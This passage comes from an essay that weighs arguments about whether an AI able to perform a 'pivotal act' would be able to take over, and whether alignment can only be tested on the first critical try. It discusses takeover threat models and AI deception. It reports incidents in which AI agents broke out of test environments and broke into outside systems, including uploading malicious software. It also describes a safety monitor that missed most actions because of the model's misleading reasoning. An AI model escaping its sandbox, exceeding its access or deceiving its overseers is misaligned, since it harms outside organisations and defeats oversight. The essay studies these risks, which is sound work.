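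Later that month, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's main commitments as internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. These commitments might make each company more careful, but they do not limit how capable its AIs become.

Amodei (2026) went further at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could build their successors. For example, a company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. The government could also block models it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable",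 partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. That is a real sacrifice for a company whose US rivals are at most a few months behind, but it shows how little time one company can gain alone. Yudkowsky's argument about rivals implies this limit, since a longer delay would let someone else take the lead.

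On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan does not settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

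A company in this position may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

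A law could remove some of this pressure by binding every American company at once. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would let the US government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts to development almost immediately. Congress had passed none of the three bills by early December. Even if Congress passed one, developers in other countries could continue.

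So far, these efforts support Yudkowsky's pessimism about politics. Companies have delayed their own work by weeks, and governments have not imposed a lasting limit on anyone. But the companies mainly complain that they cannot trust each other to slow down, a problem governments could address with inspections and penalties. The failure to restrain rivals in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that restraining them requires a superhuman AI.

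*Quickly, There's No Time* is stronger evidence that governments may act too late. The blogger thezvi reports there that in November Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Christiano also said that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect even if Congress passed it immediately.

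## Why a system that capable was said to be lethal if misaligned

Even if governments refuse to cooperate and stopping every rival takes a very capable AI, that AI might still be too weak to kill everyone. This would be the case if R were 70 on the invented scale and D were 90. The coupling, the claim that R is at least as high as D, rules this out. *AGI Ruin* supports the coupling with three claims that it does not separate, though each could be true without the others.

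The ability claim is that an AI skilled enough to carry out the rescue would also be skilled enough to take over the world. The inclination claim is that an AI this capable will steer the world toward some goal, probably a bad one, unless its developers do something difficult to prevent that. The access claim is that the rescue requires giving the AI dangerous means.

A locksmith who comes to open a jammed safe has the skill, tools and access to rob the house, whether or not they want to.

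The coupling requires only ability and access, because D depends on what a misaligned AI could do with its skills and the means it is given or can get. Inclination matters for the next premise, that a misaligned AI at that level actually would kill everyone. Showing that capable AIs have no tendency to pursue goals of their own would therefore not refute the coupling, but it would remove much of the reason to fear it.

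### What each claim needs

The ability claim requires that the weakest AI able to carry out the rescue also be able to take over. Showing that the two tasks use some of the same skills doesn't establish this. Takeover could be harder, because a rescuing AI has its developers' help and an AI that is taking over has to work against them. If, on some scale of ability, the rescue requires a 70 with people's help and a takeover requires an 80 without it, the claim fails.

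The ability claim is most convincing for acts that override everybody. An AI that destroys chips belonging to armed governments has already beaten those governments at something they would fight hard to prevent. The claim is less convincing for an act like helping inspectors find hidden data centres, which doesn't require the AI to beat anyone.

The access claim also depends on which pivotal act the AI is meant to perform. The GPU-burning AI in *AGI Ruin* would have permission to build nanotechnology, which lowers D. An AI might need a capability level of 80 to gain unauthorized access to a nanotechnology factory, but only 60 to misuse one that its operators gave it.

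Access is unavoidable only if no less dangerous tool would be enough and people cannot check what the AI does with the tool it has. Yudkowsky argued for the second condition in a conversation with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. He described megabytes of instructions going to tiny manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place, and said no human could check what all those instructions were for.

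The inclination claim needs an argument about where an AI's goals come from. *AGI Ruin* assumes two parts of that argument. "Orthogonality" is the idea that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and "instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to stay running and gain power. A third part is that training does not reliably give an AI the goal its developers wanted.

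The comparison of a working AGI to a nuclear core best fits the claim about ability. The chain reaction that makes a reactor useful can also run out of control, so engineers cannot remove the danger and keep the heat. The comparison partly fits the claim about access, since the operators load the fuel themselves. It gives little support to the claim about inclination. A core melts down for reasons that physicists understand well, and it doesn't search for ways around its control rods, while whether a capable AI would do something similar is disputed. People also survived past meltdowns and could study them, so the comparison does not show that failure would kill everyone.

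### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's main argument for the ability claim is an analogy about driving. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said that nobody can make an AI that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones just by never training it on blue cars. Steering and braking don't depend on a car's color. Developers train modern AIs by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a system until it scores well, and whatever way of driving red cars this produces will also work for blue ones.

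He added that developers could try to make a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Succeeding would be an achievement of alignment, and the AI would still have the ability. The analogy is therefore only about ability, not about whether an AI would want to drive a blue car.

Yudkowsky also offered some evidence that skills generalise. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. OpenAI then built GPT-3, a language model that could do many things after training on text, and it generalised more than even Yudkowsky had argued for. His other example was human evolution. Human brains have a region for vision but none for designing cars. Natural selection favoured people who could chip flint handaxes and outwit each other, and the resulting brains also let people build nuclear power plants.

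Ngo replied that people can make the opposite mistake, because they tend to lump different abilities together when they do not know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and assumed that anything that can see can also hear.

One problem for the analogy is that paint makes no difference to driving, whereas the difference between rescue and takeover may matter a great deal. Yudkowsky discussed a more realistic case, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is far better than people at this hard scientific problem and is no threat to anyone. He said that if designing nanotechnology took the same kind of thinking, people could perhaps do it with AlphaFold 3, which would be as safe as AlphaFold 2.

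Yudkowsky did not believe this, but he thought the question might be decisive for him. When Ngo asked what the relevant differences were, Yudkowsky did not list them. He said that anyone with a specific account of why nobody had yet built a nanotechnology designer would see that it involved different kinds of thinking. He also thought an AI good only at nanotechnology was possible. It would solve its problems the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general understanding of the world. But he did not know how to build one, and he expected developers to reach a general system first.

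That makes the ability claim a prediction about which systems people will build first. Yudkowsky insisted on this in the conversation and objected to any summary in which he called something impossible. He said that developers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build almost any kind of mind they liked. The claim could therefore be true of current methods but not of others that developers might find in time.

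### Could an AI just prove theorems?

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined one system setting theorems and another learning to prove them. The prover might become far better than any human without acquiring goals about the outside world.

Ngo reasoned that human understanding and ambition came from a shared history that an AI need not have. People evolved in harsh surroundings, competed for power in their groups, and had to relearn in each generation what their parents knew. An AI trained on mathematics would face none of this. It might therefore understand a great deal but have little agency, by which Ngo roughly meant large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for a long time. GPT-3 seemed to be an early example, since it could do some reasoning but soon lost track of what it was doing.

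Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Even a prover built like GPT-3 would need something around it to direct the search, but he thought this outer part might not have to reason about itself. A non-agentic, superhuman prover of formal theorems would plausibly be much easier to build than other powerful AIs.

He illustrated this with a story in which aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for any machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. He thought developers could then plausibly save the world by trying to build a shallow mind that had memorised huge numbers of patterns in proofs and searched through them very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure it would work.

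Yudkowsky said he would immediately switch to this research if someone gave him a pivotal act that required only a proof, but he knew of none. He could therefore grant Ngo a fairly safe superhuman prover and still maintain the coupling, since the prover might well be below D but would also be below R.

The two then discussed how much further an AI could go before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought that ordinary science is riskier than theorem-proving because people have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to plan experiments. He also gave a rough ranking of the kinds of work by risk.

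| Work | What it adds | Yudkowsky's view in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems that people supply | Search among formal statements | Perhaps possible without agency, but not pivotal |
| Analysing data that people collected | Hypotheses about the real world | More dangerous than mathematics, but not pivotal |
| Running its own research | Planning experiments for their effects | More dangerous again |
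| Designing nanotechnology | Control over powerful machinery | Possibly pivotal, and lethal if misaligned |

Ngo thought there was a wide gap between human-level intelligence and the level at which an AI would try to take over. He argued that evolution had done little to make people good at science, so it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true in a broad sense, but he thought people would overestimate how much easier it was until they knew what the two abilities had in common.

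So neither of them believed that scientific skill and the ability to take over increase exactly together. They disagreed about how large the gap is and whether an AI within it could perform a pivotal act. If an AI becomes a superb scientist at capability level 50 and could take over at level 60, the gap helps only if some pivotal act requires no more than a superb scientist.

### The very safe rock

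Soares suggested that the disagreement was close to the question of whether a system able to carry out a pivotal act would, without a lot of alignment work, use its outputs to "optimize the future" (the inclination claim). Ngo accepted that this question was decisive for one act, having an AI make progress on alignment, and perhaps for some others, but he did not think it was decisive for all of them, or necessarily for most.

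Ngo then described an AI that reasons very well for a few days but loses track of its reasoning over a week or a month, because its training never rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky thought something like this could reduce the danger, with developers limiting how much the AI attends to at once and raising the limit only as far as the job required. He warned that such limits can fail to hold, citing Transformer-XL, a language model that was trained on passages of roughly 380 words or word fragments and then handled about 4,000.

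But he felt that the discussion kept returning to what anyone would do with an AI weakened in this way. If a rock could save the world, he said, "I can build you a very safe rock." This reply applies to every proposal to make an AI safer by making it weaker, because a proposal refutes the link between capability and danger only if the same system is both safe and strong enough to carry out a pivotal act.

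The reply is a request for an example and does not prove that none exists. Ngo said the idea of a pivotal act seemed to presuppose doom by default. He admitted his own ideas about such acts were not very specific, but he offered two. An AI could help monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger strong enough to make world leaders hold AI back.

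Yudkowsky rejected monitoring because he thought countries would not agree to enough of it, and added that the AI would do little of the work. This objection is political and gives no reason to think a monitoring AI would be dangerous. His objection to using an AI to persuade world leaders does support the ability claim. He thought such an AI would have to be superhuman at manipulating people, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

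This is a good objection to an AI that persuades leaders. It is weaker against a demonstration that other scientists can repeat, because leaders could then rely on the scientists instead of trusting the AI. Yudkowsky could still say that no such demonstration would persuade governments, but that would be another claim about politics.

### Plans that stay on target

Ngo also tried to separate thinking from acting. He described an AI that receives an imaginary situation and a goal and writes a plan for getting from one to the other, but never carries anything out. Yudkowsky thought this might be somewhat safer, but that developers could turn it into the dangerous kind of AI by changing one line of code to give it the real situation as its input.

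In notes on the conversation, Soares explained why the danger would be in the plan. A plan that almost always makes whoever follows it rich and admired, whatever competitors do, must contain ways of noticing obstacles and getting around them. This is true whether the plan came from a scheming AI or a program with no desires. Soares compared such a plan to a laser that stays on a distant target by refocusing in fog and correcting for mirrors.

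People who try to switch an AI off or change its goal are obstacles to its plan, like any others. Developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they put there themselves, which Soares called a very unnatural thing to ask for. A plan can also be excellent at reaching a goal that would be terrible for everyone, so its quality doesn't reveal its goal.

On this account, the inclination claim requires that saving the world take a plan of this kind and that developers fail to control what the plan aims at. It does not require an AI to have emotions or a lust for power. Soares guessed that Ngo would find much of this plausible but would deny that the world needs such a plan. Soares expected AIs built from masses of shallow patterns to be too weak to save the world or destroy it. He expected the danger to begin after a fairly sharp change, though he admitted that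 GPT-3 had already surprised him.

Shah agreed that powerful planning was a major danger but expected things to go better than Yudkowsky did. In their conversation, he argued that imperfect safeguards can raise D, the level of intelligence at which a failure becomes fatal. If people carry out the AI's plans, for example, a lethal plan has to be complicated enough that they don't notice where it is leading. Shah thought there was a real chance that such safeguards would hold until an AI was strong enough for a pivotal act, which would make the coupling false.

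Yudkowsky replied that having people carry out the plans would not help much if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. If the plans were too weak to have much effect, he said, the AI would be useless. He compared asking for a system weak enough to be safe but able to save the world to asking for "nonwet water".

He also accused optimists of switching examples. When asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, they imagine it handing over complete recipes for nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it would be, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem. This is a fair warning, and it applies to pessimists too. A nanotechnology plan that nobody can check is a good example of a dangerous plan, but it does not show that every plan able to stop rivals would be as hard to check.

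Another of Shah's three main disagreements with Yudkowsky was that he thought an AI might end up with a good enough goal to avoid catastrophe even if its developers put little work into alignment. If so, people could survive the first run of the pivotal-act system even if the coupling held. But they would be relying on the system's goals, and could not correct the mistake if those goals turned out to be bad.

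An AI with access to more dangerous tools can be a threat with less inclination to harm people. Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. An AI with less dangerous tools that did the same might only give some bad advice.

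### The proofs of 2026

AIs were still weak at mathematics when Ngo and Yudkowsky talked about theorem provers. Five years later, AIs were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi describes ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices for an existing model.

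In October, OpenAI followed these with 372 groups of results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing. Nearly all of the results came from a single AI agent, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, had used a large swarm of agents.

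The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces Alpöge's account. He says he chose the general approach and guided the work to a suitable starting point, after which Claude moved far ahead of him. He released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics around it.

Mathematicians could check the proof without trusting Claude or understanding its reasoning. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the mathematicians ran the proof through several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result. They also used an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. This is very close to what Yudkowsky's aliens asked for, and it shows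 why a pivotal act made only of proofs would be attractive, since nobody has a comparable way to check a design for nanotechnology.

The proofs show that AIs can far exceed people at something very difficult without causing a catastrophe. Ngo was right to think this possible, but Yudkowsky had allowed for it too, so the result does not settle their disagreement. It does count against the crudest form of the inclination claim, in which an AI given any hard problem seizes every resource it can use. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls a 2014 scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI asked for the same proof turns the solar system into computing equipment.

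That is only partly reassuring. Nothing terrible happened, but this may be because the model lacked the skills or the means to take over, or because it had no tendency to try. The proofs alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. They also do not test the coupling, because proving theorems does not put a system at R.

These systems were general-purpose models, not the specialised provers that Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not say which version of Claude Alpöge used. OpenAI's ten results in August came from a version of its next major model, and thezvi reports that two other models, Sol and Fable, proved one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces. The proofs therefore don't show whether anyone could build an equally good mathematician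 that understood nothing else.

Developers had been moving away from specialised provers for some time. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* contrasts this model with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a neural network with formal mathematical tools. OpenAI described its model as a general reasoner with no special training for the contest.

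The same training system also helped to produce ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that wrote code for almost ten hours in a programming competition. This counts against Ngo's hope that AIs would gain understanding well before agency, because OpenAI was using one method to develop both. But OpenAI was developing agency on purpose, since companies want AIs that can work for hours without help, so the example does not show that an AI trained only on mathematics would have become an agent anyway.

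### How far mathematical skill spreads

In a reaction that thezvi quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to making AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building AI. He saw the proof as a serious warning and compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium would not be immediately deadly, but the same production line might soon reach that level.

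*Understanding AI* gives equal weight to the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. In that case, an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with a practical task such as planning a wedding.

One reason to expect this is that mathematics is unusually easy to train on. Its answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains. Planning a wedding is harder to train on because it takes months and people disagree about whether the wedding went well. Stopping every rival AI project is even harder to practise, and so is taking over the world. Progress on testable problems therefore won't necessarily make an AI capable of either unless the skills carry over.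 If they carry over to both at about the same rate, Yudkowsky's analogy with cars holds. If they help more with stopping rival projects than with taking over the world, an AI could become able to stop the projects first.

Developers can test whether a new training method works, so an AI that was superb only at testable work might help build a successor that was good at everything. The first AI would then be dangerous even though it could not take over by itself. But developers would have to run the successor or let the first AI run it, and they could refuse.

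Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, offer another way to examine the ability claim. If skills come as a package, the models that do best at mathematics should also do best at largely unrelated tasks. But scores could also rise together because newer models get more training in everything. A better experiment would be to train one model further on mathematics alone and see which of its other scores improved. A large improvement in planning or persuasion would support Yudkowsky, while improvement only in physics and programming would fit Ngo's picture better.

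Even a perfect correlation between benchmarks would only partly support the ability claim. It would show that models good at one thing tend to be good at others, but not whether models gain the skills for a takeover before or after the skills for a rescue. It would also not show whether a model was inclined to take over or had the access to do so, because benchmark scores do not depend on what a model would do with power or what its owners let it control.

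Some evidence bears more directly on inclination. Digi24's *Ar putea fi „cel mai important moment din istoria matematicii* (2026), drawing on The Economist, reports researchers' view that hard mathematics may teach AIs to persevere as well as to reason. Perseverance is useful in a mathematician, but in recent incidents and simulations AI agents had gone to great lengths to reach their goals, including by illegal or unauthorised means. This resembles the laser that corrects for fog, though an agent that breaks rules to finish a task is very different from one that wants to rule the world.

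One of these incidents also shows that people do not fully control what an AI can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a technology firm, without permission, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). People survived the breach and could investigate it, so it does not show that these agents were anywhere near D. But it weakens any plan that relies only on withholding dangerous tools to keep a capable AI harmless, because the AI may be able to get the tools itself.

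## Why the first use could not be rehearsed

A developer who cannot keep a capable AI harmless by withholding tools has to rely on the AI to behave safely. Engineers normally check behaviour by running a system and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that if people could go back in time after every failure, they would work out how to align an AGI within a hundred years. But he denies that practice on systems too weak to kill anyone will establish how the pivotal-act system will behave on its first use.

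### Training at a survivable level

To train a lethal system to be safe, developers would have to let it act and give it a low score if it killed or deceived them. This fails if the developers die or don't detect the deception. Training that starts with an unaligned system therefore has to happen while the system is too weak to do lethal harm.

Suppose R is 70 and D is 50. Developers can find and correct mistakes up to about 49, but the alignment they produce there has to hold at 70. Machine-learning researchers call this a distributional shift, which means that a system is used in situations unlike those it was trained on. For example, a self-driving car trained in California may drive badly in snow. Its makers can collect data in snow and try again, but the developers of a pivotal-act system might not survive to make a second attempt.

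Yudkowsky doesn't think developers could solve this by locking the system up while it trains at 70. An AI much smarter than people could be dangerous even if it only produced text, because it might manipulate the people who read it.

Developers can't practise the act either. An AI usually learns a task through a huge number of attempts, but developers can't let it fail a million times at building nanotechnology. Destroying the world's GPUs is even harder to practise, because people would notice the first failed attempt and try to prevent a second. Even a perfectly aligned AI would face these limits. The AI therefore has to learn on cheaper, safer tasks and apply its skills to something it has never done.

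But if the AI's skills carry over, its good behaviour might too, and if neither does, the AI will fail. Yudkowsky expects the skills to carry over much further than the good behaviour. An AI with false beliefs about the world makes mistakes, and training corrects those beliefs. Nothing similar corrects a goal that leads to the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Christiano partly agrees, accepting in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that an AI learns to predict the effects of its actions more robustly than it learns a habit such as being nice.

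### Problems that appear late

Some failures may not happen until an AI is strong enough for them to matter. An AI that cannot overpower its programmers never has to choose whether to do it. Yudkowsky thinks a clear opportunity to kill and replace them may first arise when the AI is already fully dangerous. Developers could stage a similar opportunity for a weaker AI and train it to refuse, but he expects the resulting fixes to be narrow and to break in a much smarter system. The people in charge would also be in a new situation, where methods that worked with weak AIs might fail.

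An AI that can deliberately look better aligned than it is can also hide its other faults. Yudkowsky guesses that this problem appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems. If so, about half of the problems would first arise in AIs that might be hiding them. He has no count of the problems and picks the middle only because he doesn't know the true order.

Researchers can try to deliberately cause later problems in a laboratory. For this to be enough, they would have to foresee every problem that could be fatal, reproduce each one faithfully and find solutions that still worked in the real system.

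A sudden jump in capability could also break several safeguards at once. Suppose a developer has three, and each misses one dangerous act in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss a given act one time in a thousand. If any act that gets past one also gets past the others, all three will miss it one time in ten.

Yudkowsky's example of many things failing together is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years their desires served that purpose well enough. Then technology such as contraception arrived, very quickly by evolution's standards, and let people satisfy the same desires without having children. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, and that careful breeding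 might keep working until those people were far more capable than anyone today.

### Learning before the critical try

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, which Christiano rejects. For example, researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, and they have standards for understanding an AI's inner workings that nobody can yet meet.

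Yudkowsky does not make the second claim in *AGI Ruin*, but he is so discouraging about almost every way of using what people learn that it is easy to see why Christiano thought he did.

Christiano is not very optimistic himself. Companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He therefore thinks having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but has a much smaller effect on the science. He also thinks no current plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of trial and revision.

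He objects to the idea of a jump from 49 to 70. Developers keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so they will also have corrected it at 55 and 65 before it reaches 70.

This would make each shift small. But if D is 50, and the system is misaligned at 51 and acts on it, the corrections at 55 and 65 come too late. One reply to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky's essay on the single try, compares this to worrying that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, helps only if the small explosions are evidence about the large one.

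Gradual training helps if an AI slightly below D behaves much like one slightly above it. It might not, because the stronger AI could succeed in taking over. But an AI would probably not know exactly where D was either. If it tried to take over too early, it would fail and give people a warning.

Christiano also responds to the claim that training would be too expensive. He expects early powerful AIs to train on small tasks that give quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. One AI might practise running chemical simulations, another writing control software and a third finding mistakes in designs, so nobody would need a million attempts at nanotechnology. This is a good answer about expense but a weaker one about danger, because the project as a whole would still be new, and it could be dangerous even if every task in it were harmless.

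Christiano thinks people can study deception early. In his view, failing to solve it would be fatal whatever other problems it was hiding, while solving it would let people see those problems and work on them, so the hidden problems make little difference to the overall chance of success. He also doubts that AIs would conceal how capable they are, since training rewards impressive work and so weeds out AIs that hold back.

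People might not know whether they had solved the problem of deception, because an AI that has stopped deceiving its developers can look just like one that has learned to deceive them better. Christiano accepts a similar point, since he thinks that above some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motivations would behave well in training because this helps them keep their influence. His argument therefore needs some check other than good behaviour, such as looking inside the AI.

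### Space probes

Yudkowsky published his essay on 4 May 2026 to answer people who kept telling him that earlier AIs would provide practice. He argues that practice makes success more likely but does not give anyone a second try. Engineers could repair the Viking 1 lander by radio until one of their repairs cut off the radio link. People can correct an AI by retraining it or switching it off, but only if the failure does not affect their ability to do so.

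His other NASA example is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that left Earth in September 1992. It flew for 330 days and lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that a valve had leaked vapours from the fuel and oxidiser, which built up in the pipes over eleven weightless months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth.

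Yudkowsky thinks the change from safe AIs to a superintelligence will be far greater than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. He also thinks AI developers understand their systems much less than NASA understood its probe.

Two failures do not show how often first attempts fail, and Viking 1 had already succeeded before its last update. A former aerospace engineer who replied to the essay gave more useful figures for cubesats, small satellites that universities and companies build from standard parts. Up to about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or lost it within days. The failure rate later dropped to about 20%, partly because serious companies launched many copies of one design, and partly because builders could buy parts that had already flown. This supports Christiano's idea of combining practised skills, although a 20% failure rate would be far too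 high for something that could kill everyone.

AIs are harder to test than satellites because an AI could recognise a test and behave differently in real use. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compares this to a spacecraft whose software contains a variable that is 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are on board. The variable affects many other parts of the program, and nobody can inspect the code. Yudkowsky makes the same point with money, saying that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they would steal a billion.

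In another way, AIs are easier to test than spacecraft. Developers can copy an AI, return the copy to the moment before a mistake and change its input, whereas NASA could not get Mars Observer back and fly it again with a different valve.

Several replies to *Irretrievability* argued that the real disagreement is about how much people can learn from weak AIs that will still apply to strong ones. The alignment researcher Sam Marks thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work on weaker AIs can reduce it substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how long people have, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Yudkowsky's examples of space probes do not settle any of these questions.

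Kokotajlo treats being "first" as a matter of degree. Sending a rocket into orbit when nobody has reached space is very much a first try, but the eleventh flight of an identical capsule with different astronauts hardly counts as one. Developers can therefore make a critical try less of a first try by running many realistic tests, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring.

He still thinks they will probably fail if they race each other, because there may be several critical tries as each generation of AIs builds the next. If each try had an independent one-third chance of failing, the probability of at least one failure in two tries would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%.

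Yudkowsky expects solutions worked out on paper to fail too, so he does not offer pure theory as an alternative to experiments. He thinks guessing the answer would be impossibly hard even with the help of some safe tries on weak systems.

### The break-ins of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into fictional targets. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and then got into the database of a company that had run the software.

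People survived these failures and studied them in detail, much as Christiano would expect. Anthropic's researchers returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it committed to its plan and made it more obvious that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet kept it from uploading the software by its chosen route.

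The researchers found no single cause, but they found that extra alignment training reduced the biased reasoning behind the incident. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

The incidents give less reason for optimism about rehearsal. Anthropic had tested its models' alignment before release, but the tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company's first explanation was also wrong. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were explaining away strong evidence that they were not in one.

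A false statement about internet access cannot explain every case, either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

One of Anthropic's own safeguards had a similar weakness. An automated monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. This is a small example of one fault defeating two protections, because the bad reasoning that led the model to attack also kept the monitor from flagging many of its actions.

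The newer models, which did better, took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in these tests, so the results do not show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

Overall, the incidents support Christiano's claim that people can learn from failures, but also Yudkowsky's doubts that they can learn enough from tests. Anthropic discovered the problem because something had gone wrong in the real world. Below D, people can recover from a failure like this and learn from it afterwards.

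Christiano's worry about institutions also looks justified. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises in respecting boundaries. Its tests at the time showed only a small difference in alignment, and it released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable. It now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

### Whether every failure would be fatal

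The fourth premise of the first-try argument is that misaligned operation at or above D is fatal to everyone. The misalignment in Anthropic's incidents was recklessness in pursuing a task. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. A system above D with the same recklessness could do enormous damage, but people might survive it.

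Yudkowsky concedes in his essay that some mistakes with a superintelligence would not kill everyone, and says his warning is about sufficiently severe ones. The premise is therefore too strong, and a weaker version, that misaligned operation above D would quite likely be fatal, is easier to defend. Christiano accepts something close to this. He thinks that if incredibly powerful AIs were unaligned, people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over their future.

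With this change, the conclusion is about risk. If a misaligned pivotal-act system had a 60% chance of killing everyone, nobody could responsibly run it in the hope of surviving and learning from the failure.

Another reply to the essay pointed out that an AI attempting a takeover would also be doing it for the first time. This might not help people much, because the AI only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent and could try again if nobody noticed a failed attempt. But if people caught the attempt and shut the system down, they would have survived a failure above D and could learn from it. The first run is then critical only if the AI would succeed, which is why Carlsmith ties the critical try to AIs' ability to take over.

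## Pivotal capability and takeover capability as rival markers

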